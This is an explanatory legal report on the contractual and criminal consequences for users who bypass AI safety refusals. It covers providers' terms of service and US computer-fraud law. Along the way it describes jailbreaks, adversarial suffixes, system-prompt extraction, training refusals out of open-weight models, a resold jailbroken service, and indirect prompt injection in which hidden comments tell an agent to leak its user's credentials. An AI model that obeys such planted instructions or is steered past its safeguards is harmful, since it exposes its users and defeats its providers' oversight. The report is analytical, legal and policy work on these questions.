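# Legal consequences for users who circumvent AI safety refusals

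## What bypassing a refusal is and how law can reach it

Companies that offer AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini train and configure them to refuse some requests, such as those for working malware or instructions for building a weapon. A refusal occurs when a model declines a request because its training or the provider's rules forbid the answer. Some users get around refusals out of curiosity, to test the product, or to obtain or sell material that the provider wanted to withhold. Whether this is illegal depends on the country, the means they used and what they did with the answer.

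Most of the relevant laws are older than the technology, and the drafters of the older statutes did not anticipate a machine that a person can persuade to ignore its instructions. In the United States, the main statute against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), dates from 1986. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, dates from 1998. Britain, the European Union, Japan and China have their own rules on computer misuse and digital locks.

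### Where refusals come from

A safeguard is any measure that limits what a model will produce, and providers combine several. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which preceded the release of GPT-6 Astra, lists trained refusals, automatic classifiers, offline detection and threat disruption. Anthropic gives a similar list for its Claude Fable 5 model: classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring.

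After a model has learned to predict text, its developer adds a first layer of protection by training it further so that it tends to decline certain requests. This tendency is spread across the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, and no line of code lists the forbidden subjects. A user can get past this layer by phrasing a request so that it looks unlike anything in the safety training, or so that the model's tendency to follow instructions conflicts with its tendency to decline. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls these approaches "mismatched generalization" and "competing objectives".

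Trained refusals have become much harder to bypass. On OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But refusals are still not guaranteed, and repeated attempts make a bypass more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore includes a test that the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a series of attempts.

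Filters are classifiers, separate from the model, that check the user's message, the model's answer or both, and block what they classify as forbidden. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair, one for the input and one that checks the answer as the model produces it. The later design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it, since a disguised answer can look harmless on its own. A user bypasses a filter by getting forbidden content past it in a form the classifier doesn't recognize.

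An operator is a company that builds a product on its own model or someone else's. It can also write a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. These instructions might limit a shopping assistant to shopping. A user bypasses them by writing other instructions that the model follows instead.

Account controls govern who may use which model, and for how long. OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it rates as higher risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two forms, with extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity on the general-use form. Providers can also watch for misuse and ban the people responsible. A user can evade these controls with a false name, a new account or another customer's key, without any skill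 with language.

For legal purposes, the layers differ in how closely they resemble a lock. A login that requires a key is a familiar barrier, while a trained refusal is a tendency in a system the user has permission to address. *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024), the best-known argument that some bypasses amount to hacking, describes restrictions as "hard-coded", which fits a filter better than it fits training.

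A refusal also doesn't mean that the request was illegal. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that usage policies generally prohibit more than the law does. Anthropic set out to block penetration testing on Fable 5, although security professionals do it every day with their clients' consent. The company also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that it would rather allow, because it accepts wrongly blocking some requests to catch more of the dangerous ones. A user who bypasses a refusal may therefore get an answer that was lawful to request and to have.

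### Four acts that share a name

A jailbreak is input written to make a model give an answer that its safeguards are meant to prevent. Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow the writer's instructions over those of the provider or operator. The two overlap, and authors distinguish them differently. According to NIST, the model's own user typically carries out a jailbreak. NIST calls prompt injection direct when the user supplies the overriding instructions, and indirect when a third party plants them in a web page or document that the model later reads. Kilovaty uses "prompt injection" for what NIST would call a jailbreak.

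Indirect prompt injection raises a separate legal problem because the victim is often the user. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* gives the example of hidden comments that direct an AI agent to leak its user's credentials. A finding that one kind of prompt injection is illegal therefore does little to show whether another kind is. Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney examine the legality of different types under the CFAA in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*

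Providers sometimes use "jailbreak" more narrowly than researchers do. In June 2026 a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had gotten Claude Fable 5 to produce sensitive material on explosives and other subjects. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. Many successful bypasses would not meet that definition.

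News reports and even legal commentary also run together four acts that have little in common in law.

The simplest way to bypass a refusal is to persuade the model with words. The user has an account, types into the provider's text box, and receives an answer that the provider did not want to give. The user doesn't enter anyone else's account or take anyone's password, so any legal case has to treat the refusal itself as a boundary.

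Extracting a system prompt means getting a model to reveal its standing instructions. NIST notes that companies can regard these instructions as commercial secrets, and cites research in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. Any injury is to confidentiality and has little to do with safety. Anthropic, for example, publishes its own system prompts and does not try to stop Claude from revealing them, though an operator that has spent money on a secret prompt may object to its disclosure.

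Using stolen credentials to access an AI service is an ordinary computer crime, just as it would be if the credentials were for a bank account. It gets confused with bypassing filters because some people do both, as Microsoft alleged in its suit over the group it calls Storm-2139.

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can train the refusals away on their own machine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that developers of such models seldom report how well the models resist this kind of tampering. Because the user never accesses the provider's computers, laws against unauthorized access don't apply, and the provider has no account to close. That leaves the licence that came with the download. Longpre and colleagues report that many researchers test Meta's Llama models partly because no one can cut off their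 access for doing so.

### The ladder of consequences

A person who gets round a refusal can face five kinds of consequence, and can face several at once.

| Consequence | Who brings it about | What it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Account ban | The provider | The provider's own judgment that the user broke its rules |
| Contract claim | The provider, in a civil court | A breach of the terms of service and a remedy worth suing for |
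| Civil claim under a statute | The provider or another injured party | Conduct that a statute such as the CFAA or section 1201 forbids |
| Prosecution for the bypass itself | The state | A crime in getting past the safeguard, even if the answer is harmless |
| Prosecution for what the user made or did | The state | A crime in the output or its use, by whatever route the user got it |

An AI company can ban a user without going to court and with little proof. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney gave no warning or explanation when it repeatedly suspended an artist who was testing whether its image generator copied existing works. Suspensions without refunds soon cost users hundreds of dollars, and blocks on their credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open new accounts.

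Providers ban users under the terms of service, a contract that users accept when they sign up and that includes the usage policy. If a user breaches it, the provider can close the account or sue. Users may struggle to work out what they have agreed to. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) gives the example of Google's Gemini, where a developer has to read the terms for the Gemini interface, broader Google terms and a separate policy on prohibited uses.

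Claims under a statute carry more weight because the legislature has defined the wrong and the provider need not rely on its own terms. The CFAA allows both private suits and prosecutions. It depends on authorization, meaning permission to use a computer or part of it. Kilovaty argues that a user who deliberately bypasses a model's restrictions exceeds that permission and obtains information by doing so. If so, the user could be prosecuted for the bypass alone.

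Prosecuting a user for the output or its use requires no such theory. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) calls it legally straightforward when a user jailbreaks an AI agent to commit a crime, because he performed the act and intended it, and so is guilty. The jailbreak matters more to the developer's liability than to his. Sometimes the output is itself the crime. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly asking a model for certain content, particularly images and video, can be illegal in some jurisdictions, even for a tester. The AlienChat verdict in China, against the makers of a companion chatbot, concerned obscene material.

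Headlines can obscure the difference between these two kinds of prosecution, but most of the practical questions depend on it. One way to tell them apart is to imagine the case without the safeguard. If a man builds a bomb from a chatbot's instructions, his crime is the same whether he tricked the chatbot, used one that never refused, or found the instructions in a library. Prosecutors may cite the trick as evidence of intent, but they do not need it. If he reads the answer and does nothing with it, only a law against the bypass itself could reach him, unless the content is one of the few kinds that are illegal to make or possess.

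Arrests can follow from chats with no reported bypass. Constantin (2026), in *You are never truly anonymous*, describes a Florida woman whom deputies arrested at home after Anthropic reported a Claude chat in which she allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. A count of people arrested over their chatbot use would include her, so it would not show whether jailbreaks are legal.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks also takes into account how much the model's answer adds to an attacker's means. One of its hypothetical examples is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. Anthropic would have rated that jailbreak as serious in December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, but the same jailbreak rates zero today because every scanner detects it. Even Kilovaty allows that the law may need a new approach to authorization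 that considers the user's state of mind and the content generated. That would bring the offence of bypassing much closer to the offences that already cover harmful content.

### Three users

Three invented users can stand for the situations that the law has to sort out.

A hobbyist asks a model a question from an account he pays for, and the model refuses. He rephrases the question as a role-play, and the model answers. He keeps the answer but does nothing with it. This is a bare bypass, with no theft and no victim. Unless the law forbids him to possess the answer, the case against him has to rest on the bypass itself or on his contract.

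A university researcher sends 500 bypass prompts from her own account, reports the results to the provider and publishes them. This is good-faith research, which means testing done to find and report flaws, with care to avoid harm. Yet she looks worse than the hobbyist in the provider's logs because she attempted a forbidden bypass 500 times. Publishing complicates her position further, since Anthropic's scale gives a technique the full score for discoverability if it is already public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Anthropic also runs a program that accepts researchers' reports of possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, so she would have somewhere to send her report for that model at least.

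A seller offers customers a tool that strips out filters and runs on stolen account keys. At least the filter-stripping part of this business has real counterparts. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd, August 2026) describes Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot that advertises to cybercriminals and publishes five price tiers. Researchers at ThreatDown found that it was reselling jailbroken access to Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's AI company. The invented seller is the most likely of the three to end up in court but the least useful as a precedent, because a judge could rule against him on the stolen keys alone without considering the filters.

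### What each kind of evidence can show

A statute's wording shows what a court could punish, and scholars' arguments about that wording show how a prosecutor might read it. Those arguments can sound more settled than they are. Kilovaty writes that generating malicious code in this way is "undoubtedly access without authorization", but a judge may disagree. A complaint in a civil suit shows what a plaintiff alleged. A verdict shows what a court did punish, though it is important to check which offence it names.

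Surveys and interviews show what people fear, and fear can keep researchers from their work even when the legal risk is slight. But these methods tend to miss the people whom fear has affected most. Longpre et al. based their account of researchers' worries on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and they acknowledge that this left out anyone already deterred from such research by uncertainty about liability.

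## What providers' terms forbid and what a breach can cost

The hobbyist who turned a refused question into a role-play has very likely broken his contract with the provider. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXSI (the new name of xAI, which makes Grok) all forbid users to bypass safeguards and claim the power to suspend those who do. It is much more doubtful that any of them could also make him pay.

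### The wording of the bans

OpenAI's ban is the shortest. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, list "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing" among forbidden uses but define neither. As written, the ban on testing covers even a person whose attempts all fail. In the same policies, OpenAI permits research, model evaluation and benchmarking but does not explain how to distinguish evaluation from safety testing. Its *Terms of Use* (2026), effective January 1, separately forbid users to bypass "protective measures or safety mitigations".

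Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which the tracking site ConductAtlas dates to November 12, 2026, is more specific. It forbids users to "intentionally" bypass guardrails, for example by jailbreaking or prompt injection, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". A user who reworded a question to clear up an apparent misunderstanding could argue that he didn't intend to bypass anything. Anthropic also tells users that being blocked is not in itself a sign of a violation.

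Google and SpaceXSI both forbid "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection". Google's *Terms of Service* (2026), effective July 30, make an exception for the company's own safety and bug testing programs. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective August 14, exempts members of an official red team and anyone with the company's written consent. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also allows Google to make exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, but a scientist has no right to one. At all four companies, a tester's position depends on the provider's permission, not on how carefully she works.

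Most of the enforcement powers are in the companion contracts, which include Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective October 8, and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on October 27. Some of these contracts contain an indemnity, which is the user's promise to cover losses and legal costs the provider incurs because of the user's conduct.

| Provider and versions | Bans bypassing safeguards | Exception for testing | When it may suspend a user | Indemnity | Reports to authorities |
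|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: policies of November 20, 2026; terms of January 1, 2026 | Yes, and "unsolicited safety testing" | Case-by-case approval | It determines that the user broke the rules | From businesses and organizations only | Child sexual abuse material |
| Anthropic: policy of November 12, 2026; terms of October 8, 2025 | Yes, if intentional | Prior authorization | It believes that the user broke the terms | From all users | Any user information, at its discretion |
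| Google: terms of July 30, 2026; AI policy of December 17, 2024 | Yes | Its own testing programs; other exceptions possible | The breach is material or repeated, or the conduct causes harm | From businesses and organizations only | No clause in these terms |
| SpaceXSI: policy of August 14, 2026; terms of October 27, 2026 | Yes | Official red team or written consent | It determines, at its sole discretion, that the user broke the rules | From all users except European consumers | Child sexual abuse material |

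None of the four providers' terms specifies an amount that a user would owe for a jailbreak. All four cap the company's liability to the user, in most cases at the greater of a fixed sum ($100 or $200) and the fees the user recently paid, but they set no such cap on the user's liability to the company.

Microsoft revised the code of conduct for its Copilot assistant in the *Copilot Terms of Use* (2025), effective October 24, 2025. ConductAtlas reports a further update from September 30, 2026. US residents must bring disputes individually to private arbitration rather than court. Under the older *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms*, Microsoft required more of ordinary users than OpenAI or Google does now, because users agreed to indemnify it for losses and lawyers' fees arising from a breach.

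The Chinese company DeepSeek also gives itself broad powers. According to Search Engine Journal, the January 2025 version of its terms let DeepSeek alone decide whether a user had broken the rules, and then warn or suspend the user, close the account, or bar the user from registering again. DeepSeek could also report suspected illegality to the authorities and charge the user for its costs, including travel expenses. Developers are subject to separate terms, DeepSeek's *Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026), in a version effective April 29, 2026.

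*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* compared five providers' terms from November 2025 and found that they varied substantially. A year later, the terms on jailbreaking differ mostly in their exceptions and remedies.

### A contract claim, step by step

If a provider sued the hobbyist for breach of contract, it would have to show that he accepted the terms, that he broke them and that it lost something as a result. It would also have to ask for a remedy that a court could grant.

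Several providers treat use of a service as agreement to its terms. Google does so whether or not the user has signed in. According to the trade blog Strategic Revenue, anyone who kept using Microsoft's covered services after September 30, 2026 accepted its new Services Agreement. US courts are more likely to enforce terms when the user had clear notice and clicked to agree than when the only notice was a link at the bottom of a page. Someone who registered for an account will usually find it hard to deny having agreed.

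The provider also has to rely on the version of its policies that was in force when the user sent the prompt. OpenAI announced its current usage policies on October 21, 2026, and they took effect on November 20, so a prompt sent on November 1 falls under the earlier version.

A provider that alleges a breach can usually prove what the user typed, because it has the conversation in its logs. The dispute would be about what the terms mean. "Adversarial prompting" could describe a sophisticated attack or a second, more tactful attempt at the same question. Breach of contract doesn't normally require bad intent, so the word "intentionally" in Anthropic's terms gives its users a defence they would otherwise lack.

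Most claims against a single user would fail because the provider could show little or no loss. Contract damages are meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. If the hobbyist had kept his, the provider would have produced one fewer answer. Answering a forbidden question takes about as much computing as answering a permitted one, and he pays for his account. Staff may have spent time on his case, but the company employs them to monitor everyone anyway.

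Damage to the provider's reputation could be larger if a user posted the answer and it spread. The provider would then have to show that customers left because of that post rather than the many other published jailbreaks. If someone used the answer to hurt a third person, the injury would be the victim's loss, not the provider's, unless the victim sued the provider and won.

The indemnity exists for that last case and is potentially the most expensive clause for a user. Anthropic asks every consumer to cover its losses and reasonable lawyers' fees from a "breach or alleged breach". An individual who uses ChatGPT or Gemini for personal use does not make this promise.

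Under Anthropic's terms, the user agrees that "it would be difficult to determine the damages" from a breach of the rules on use, and that any breach would cause irreparable harm. The user also waives any requirement that Anthropic prove actual damage, but only when Anthropic seeks an injunction, which is a court order to stop. The waiver does not help the company collect money, and a judge may still want evidence of harm before granting an injunction.

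A provider could avoid the problem by setting a price in advance. The social network X, an affiliate of SpaceXSI, does this for bulk copying of posts. According to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*, X's terms of January 15, 2026 charge $15,000 for every million posts that a rule-breaker requests, views or accesses within 24 hours. The same terms ban jailbreaking, but the charge is for scraping. Courts tend to enforce fixed sums only when they are a reasonable estimate of the loss, and the loss from one role-play is hard to estimate.

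**Remedy.** If the provider cannot show a loss, a court may award it a token sum or nothing, and even reaching that result is expensive. OpenAI's terms require both sides to try informal negotiation for 60 days and then go to arbitration, unless the user opted out in time. OpenAI may still go straight to court for an order against "unauthorized use or abuse". Anthropic would sue in San Francisco, Google in Santa Clara County and SpaceXSI in Texas. A court order for a hobbyist to stop would achieve little more than closing his account.

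### Why providers suspend instead

A provider can suspend a user's account without having to sue. Anthropic need only "believe" that the user broke its terms, and it can suspend the account without notice and keep the rest of the subscription fee. It may instead warn the user or slow down their access. SpaceXSI may also suspend an account without notice and generally gives no refund.

Google enforces its terms more gradually. According to its help page on enforcing the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, it uses automated detection and human review to look for prompt injections, among other things. Google notifies a user when it confirms a violation, and may impose restrictions after repeated violations. These can extend beyond the AI product to his whole Google account, so a persistent jailbreaker may also lose access to his email. OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI offer an appeal in their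 terms, and Anthropic explains its appeal process on a support page.

The contracts don't show how often providers use these powers, so evidence on actual bans has to come from elsewhere. All four companies state that they keep their rights if they delay in enforcing a term, so a user is still in breach even if OpenAI has ignored the jailbreaking for two years.

### Are the terms a mirage?

Beyond the difficulty over loss in individual cases, Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, question more generally whether AI companies have the legal rights their terms seem to assume.

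AI companies may have little to license. A licence permits something the owner could otherwise forbid, and for software the right to forbid usually comes from copyright. Model weights may be too purely functional for copyright to protect. The companies generally don't claim to own the outputs, and such a claim would probably fail. OpenAI, for instance, assigns any rights it has in an output to the user.

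A company might rely instead on contract law, which in the United States is mainly state law. But federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that protect the same rights as copyright, a doctrine called pre-emption. If Congress has left a text free for anyone to copy, a contract that forbids copying it may in effect create a private copyright. Some courts refuse to enforce such contracts and others enforce them, so the result depends partly on where the case is heard. Henderson and Lemley also expect the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act to be of little help to companies.

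Even a valid contract binds only the people who made it. If a user posts a jailbroken answer online, a stranger who never agreed to the provider's terms can copy it without breaching them.

Henderson and Lemley expect terms against competition to be even harder to enforce than terms on responsible use, though they consider the enforceability of both uncertain. A ban on training a rival model with a company's outputs can be challenged under antitrust law, the doctrine against misusing intellectual property, and public policy. A ban on making weapons or bypassing safeguards is less open to these challenges. Some clauses combine the two purposes. For example, OpenAI's rules against training substitute models include a ban on circumventing safeguards to extract a model's protected reasoning.

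One reply is that a contract can bind people without any copyright. A gym, for example, can forbid its members to film in the changing rooms although it owns no copyright in the footage. Henderson and Lemley partly accept this, allowing that terms may be enforceable contracts even where the company owns nothing. They note that the law treats access to information differently from copying it, and they suggest that AI companies really sell access to computing power.

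A ban on jailbreaking a hosted model governs how customers use the company's computers, regardless of who owns the outputs. The pre-emption argument therefore seems weaker against this ban than against a ban on reusing outputs. It is stronger for a model that people download, because the developer provides no continuing service and has only the licence to rely on. The *Mirage* argument is strongest for a user who trains the refusals out of such a model on his own machine.

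Henderson and Lemley also wrote that, as of 2024, no model maker had tried to enforce its terms with monetary penalties or an injunction, although good test cases existed. The usual licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion has prohibitions that would cover fake intimate images of real people, yet its makers had not sued any of the many users who produced them. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue website operators over such images, but under a state statute. Since AI companies can afford lawyers, Henderson and Lemley suspect that they haven't sued because their legal case is weak. That may be part of the reason, but a company with an enforceable contract would also stay out of court if it could prove no loss and could close the account for free.

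California lawmakers have been less sceptical of such terms. The state's AI Transparency Act makes providers include a licence term requiring licensees to preserve a system's ability to mark its output as AI-made. Providers must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled that ability. Henderson and Lemley would prefer statutes that separate harmful uses from harmless ones. They concede that weak terms leave companies with fewer tools against misuse, but see a benefit in discouraging less good-faith research.

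### Consumers in Europe, and minors

European law focuses more on whether the contract is fair than on who owns an output. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts, a term that the consumer had no chance to negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the parties' rights to the consumer's disadvantage. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract can remain in force. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including those that demand disproportionately high compensation from a consumer and those that let a business end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, except on serious grounds. Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 applies much the same test.

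The ban on jailbreaking would probably pass, since a provider has a clear reason for it and the user loses nothing by complying. The remedies are more vulnerable, and the companies' European terms suggest that their lawyers agree. The version of Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) for Denmark repeats the US ban on jailbreaking word for word, but it puts the contract under the law of the user's own country and lets users sue in their local courts. SpaceXSI drops the indemnity for European consumers. It also says that it will suspend them only on a "reasonable and valid basis", but that it may suspend other users for no reason where the law permits.

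These protections are for consumers, whom SpaceXSI defines as people acting wholly or mainly outside their trade, business, craft or profession. The wording is close to that of the British statute. A hobbyist easily qualifies, but a university researcher who tests models for a living may not.

Minors are even harder to sue, because in most US states, and in England with some exceptions, a person under 18 can usually get out of a contract of this kind. Anthropic allows only adults to use its consumer service, so a 15-year-old who uses Claude is in breach whether or not he jailbreaks it. OpenAI and SpaceXSI accept users from 13 with a parent's permission, and DeepSeek asks anyone under 18 to get a guardian's consent. SpaceXSI and Google also make the parent responsible for what the child does on the service. It is doubtful that this would bind a parent who never saw the terms, but any provider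 can close a child's account without the parent's agreement.

### The three users

The hobbyist has breached all four companies' terms, unless his argument about intention succeeds at Anthropic. He can expect a warning or a suspension if anyone notices. A claim for damages against him would be worth almost nothing, and it would be even weaker if he lives in Europe or is under 18.

The researcher is more exposed, even though her purpose is better. Her 500 prompts count as "unsolicited safety testing" under OpenAI's terms whether or not any of them works. Sending Anthropic a report afterwards doesn't count as prior authorization, and her published paper would be evidence of the breach. If a provider said its engineers had spent a week repairing the flaw she revealed, she could answer that the flaw already existed and needed repair anyway. If her university holds the account, the indemnities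 that OpenAI and Google require only from organizations could apply to the university, but only if a third party brings a claim. The most likely consequence is that she loses access to the models she studies. If Anthropic bans her and she opens a second account to finish the work, she commits a further breach.

The seller breaks the most rules, and the provider can measure the loss he has caused by the price of the computing that his customers used and he didn't pay for. Anthropic forbids unauthorized resale and stolen payment methods. SpaceXSI specifically bans "operating websites offering violative outputs from our Services in exchange for payment". An injunction would also help the provider, since the seller can replace a closed account within minutes.

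Yet contract law fits his case poorly in one respect, because the keys he uses belong to other people, who agreed to the terms when they opened their accounts. Unless he also has an account, the provider would have to argue that he accepted its terms by using a service he had broken into. His customers may never have seen those terms. A provider would do better with a claim that doesn't require an agreement, such as one under the CFAA.

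## How US computer fraud law applies to prompts

Unlike a contract claim, a claim under the CFAA depends on authorization, which Congress did not define. The internet had only about 2,000 computers when Congress passed the law in 1986, according to *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025), a critique by the digital rights group EFF. Courts have disagreed about what the law covers, mostly in cases about employees and websites, neither of which closely resembles a chatbot.

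### The two offences

The statute (official text on GovInfo) contains seven groups of offences. Two offences could plausibly apply to someone who only sends prompts. Section 1030(a)(2) covers obtaining information from a computer, or part of one, that the person had no permission to enter. Section 1030(a)(5)(A) covers damaging a computer by sending it something.

| Element | Obtaining information, 1030(a)(2)(C) | Causing damage, 1030(a)(5)(A) |
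|---|---|---|
| Act | Accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access | Transmitting a program, information, code or command |
| State of mind | Intentional access | Knowing transmission and intentional damage |
| Result | The person obtains information | The computer suffers damage that the person had no authorization to cause |
| Computer | Any "protected computer" | Any "protected computer" |
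| Usual maximum sentence for a first offence | One year; five if the motive was profit, the act furthered another crime or a civil wrong, or the information was worth over $5,000 | One year; ten if the act caused a listed harm, such as physical injury or a $5,000 loss |

Courts treat practically any computer on the internet as protected under the CFAA, so a provider's servers qualify. Most AI users have accounts, so a case against them would usually depend on the phrase "exceeds authorized access". The statute defines this as using permitted access to obtain or alter "information in the computer" that the user "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". The CFAA also punishes attempts, so if a bypass is a crime, an unsuccessful attempt can be one too.

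Damage means "impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs, systems or information. A user who merely learns something he shouldn't usually has not caused damage.

Private plaintiffs can sue only if the violation involved one of five listed harms, and most rely on a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The other four are interference with medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to certain federal government computers. Loss includes the cost of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring the system, as well as revenue lost because service was interrupted. Engineers' time could therefore count for more here than in a contract claim, though the Supreme Court has indicated that the loss must come from technological harm of the kind that hacking causes. A prosecutor who charges the basic information offence does not have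 to prove any loss.

### Van Buren and the gates

The Supreme Court narrowed the information offence in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police officer, had valid access to a police database and looked up information in it to sell to a third party, who was part of an FBI sting. Prosecutors won a felony conviction by arguing that he had exceeded his authorized access because he searched for an improper purpose.

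The Court reversed it by six votes to three, in an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett. The Court set out a "gates-up-or-down" test, which applies to the computer as a whole and to each area within it. A person violates the CFAA by entering when the gate is down, but when it is up he may enter, and his reasons don't matter under the statute. A worker who misuses information from behind an open gate can still lose his job, but he has not violated the CFAA.

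A provider's ban on jailbreaking closely resembles the police department's ban on private searches in *Van Buren v. United States*. Both restrict how people may use a system they're allowed to access, so a user who has broken only the terms of service has a strong defence. That defence isn't complete, because the Court declined in a footnote to decide whether only technical barriers can bar access or whether contracts and policies can too. American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* therefore concludes that the Court did not fully resolve the lower courts' disagreement. A provider relying on its terms alone would have to explain why they barred access when the police department's policy didn't.

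The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, had already considered websites that have no login. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2019), a company had copied millions of LinkedIn profiles against LinkedIn's express wishes. The court held that this probably did not violate the CFAA, because no password or other authentication protected the profiles. The legal scholar Sacharoff says the ruling partly adopted a "code-based" test, under which access is unauthorized only if the intruder bypasses a technical barrier. The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in 2022, after *Van Buren*, reasoning that a public website has no gate to raise or lower.

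*hiQ* directly helps only users of chatbots that are open to anyone, and only with respect to accessing the service. Its emphasis on authentication may matter more, because most refusals are not gates if a gate has to involve authentication. A password check depends on who the user is, whereas a trained refusal depends mainly on what the user typed, so a stranger and a long-standing customer will often be refused the same request.

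Account controls depend on who the user is, so a person who invents a professional identity to reach a restricted model has bypassed something much closer to a login than a refusal is.

Providers can also revoke a particular person's access. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company had entered Facebook with passwords that users willingly shared. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could revoke the company's access, and that the company violated the CFAA by continuing after a cease-and-desist letter. Refusing to answer one question does not revoke a customer's access in this way, because the customer can still ask others.

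### The case for treating a refusal as a gate

*Hacking Generative AI* (Kilovaty, 2025) makes the fullest argument on the other side. It argues that a jailbreak, which it calls prompt injection, lets users reach portions of the AI that its developers did not authorize them to reach, and that these users therefore exceed their authorized access.

He starts from the premise that every generative AI system has code that separates permitted content from forbidden content. He reads *Van Buren* as making authorization depend on whether code stops a person from doing something. On that reading, a user who knowingly bypasses the code acts without authorization.

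Kilovaty compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text, and so reads, changes or deletes records without permission. Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of computer crime, regards SQL injection as unauthorized and illegal. Kilovaty thinks prompt injection should be treated the same way, because in both cases the attacker's input produces a result that code would normally prevent.

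He finds the remaining elements easier to establish. He argues that a model's answer is information whether the system stored it or generated it. Intent can be apparent from the prompt itself when it contains text that would be hard to add by accident. In one of his examples, a model refused to write a social media post encouraging drunk driving, then wrote it after researchers added a string of letters and symbols designed to defeat the refusal.

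Kerr distinguishes code that forms a "real barrier" from code that is only a "speed bump", a distinction Kilovaty concedes is difficult to apply to generative AI. Kilovaty also sees a problem in using the value of information to separate felonies from misdemeanours, because malware may be extremely dangerous but have no obvious price, while a harmless customer list may be worth more than $5,000. He would reserve prosecution for a limited set of harmful prompt injections.

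Of these steps, intent is the strongest after *Van Buren*, at least when a user deliberately tries to defeat a refusal. The point about information is weaker than Kilovaty suggests. The definition of exceeding authorized access refers to information "in the computer", and the Court wrote of information located in areas such as files, folders and databases. A system prompt is already in the computer when a user extracts it, and so, in a sense, is a passage of training data that the model has memorized. But an answer that the model composes in response to a role-play did not exist before the user asked for it, so it is strange to describe it as information obtained from an off-limits area of the computer.

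The database analogy has a similar weakness. SQL injection defeats the permissions that determine who may read other people's records in a database, but there may be no equivalent permissions inside a language model. Bush and Gray explain in *Prompt Injection Hacking* that a model processes the operator's instructions and outside content as a single stream of tokens, the fragments of text it works with, and that no enforced boundary separates what it should trust from what it shouldn't. They are warning companies about a security risk, but a defence lawyer could use the same fact to argue that there was no gate.

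Kilovaty's argument is stronger for a separate filter than for a trained refusal, because a user who gets a disguised request past a filter has defeated a technical barrier. But the filter still controls what the system will accept or produce, not which parts of the computer the user may enter.

### Which part of the model is off limits?

Siva Kumar and colleagues focus on what counts as a separate "area" of an AI system, a question they say Kilovaty leaves largely unexplored. An area may be a folder or a database on a traditional computer, while a chatbot's system prompt or underlying model could count as one, or the chatbot may have no separate areas.

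They find support in *Van Buren* for two readings. On the narrower one, a person exceeds authorized access only by entering another part of the computer. A user who types into the provider's prompt box and receives an answer in the usual way has not done that. They compare the user to a thief who stands outside a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret, which may be wrong for other reasons but is not breaking in.

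On the broader reading, a user can violate the statute by obtaining information from an off-limits area, even without entering it. A safety filter might then mark the boundary of that area. A restriction in the terms of service might too, but this would nearly undo the result in *Van Buren*, where the officer also obtained information for a purpose his employer's rules prohibited.

They therefore conclude, more cautiously than Kilovaty, that there is a reasonable but not definitive case for liability when someone with an account bypasses a refusal. Legal scholarship can only predict how courts will rule, and a prediction is especially uncertain when it depends on a metaphor about gates that the Court applied to a police database.

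They also sort attacks by whether the prompt injection is direct or indirect, and by whether it only retrieves information or also harms the system.

| Attack | Information offence, (a)(2)(C) | Damage offence, (a)(5)(A) |
|---|---|---|
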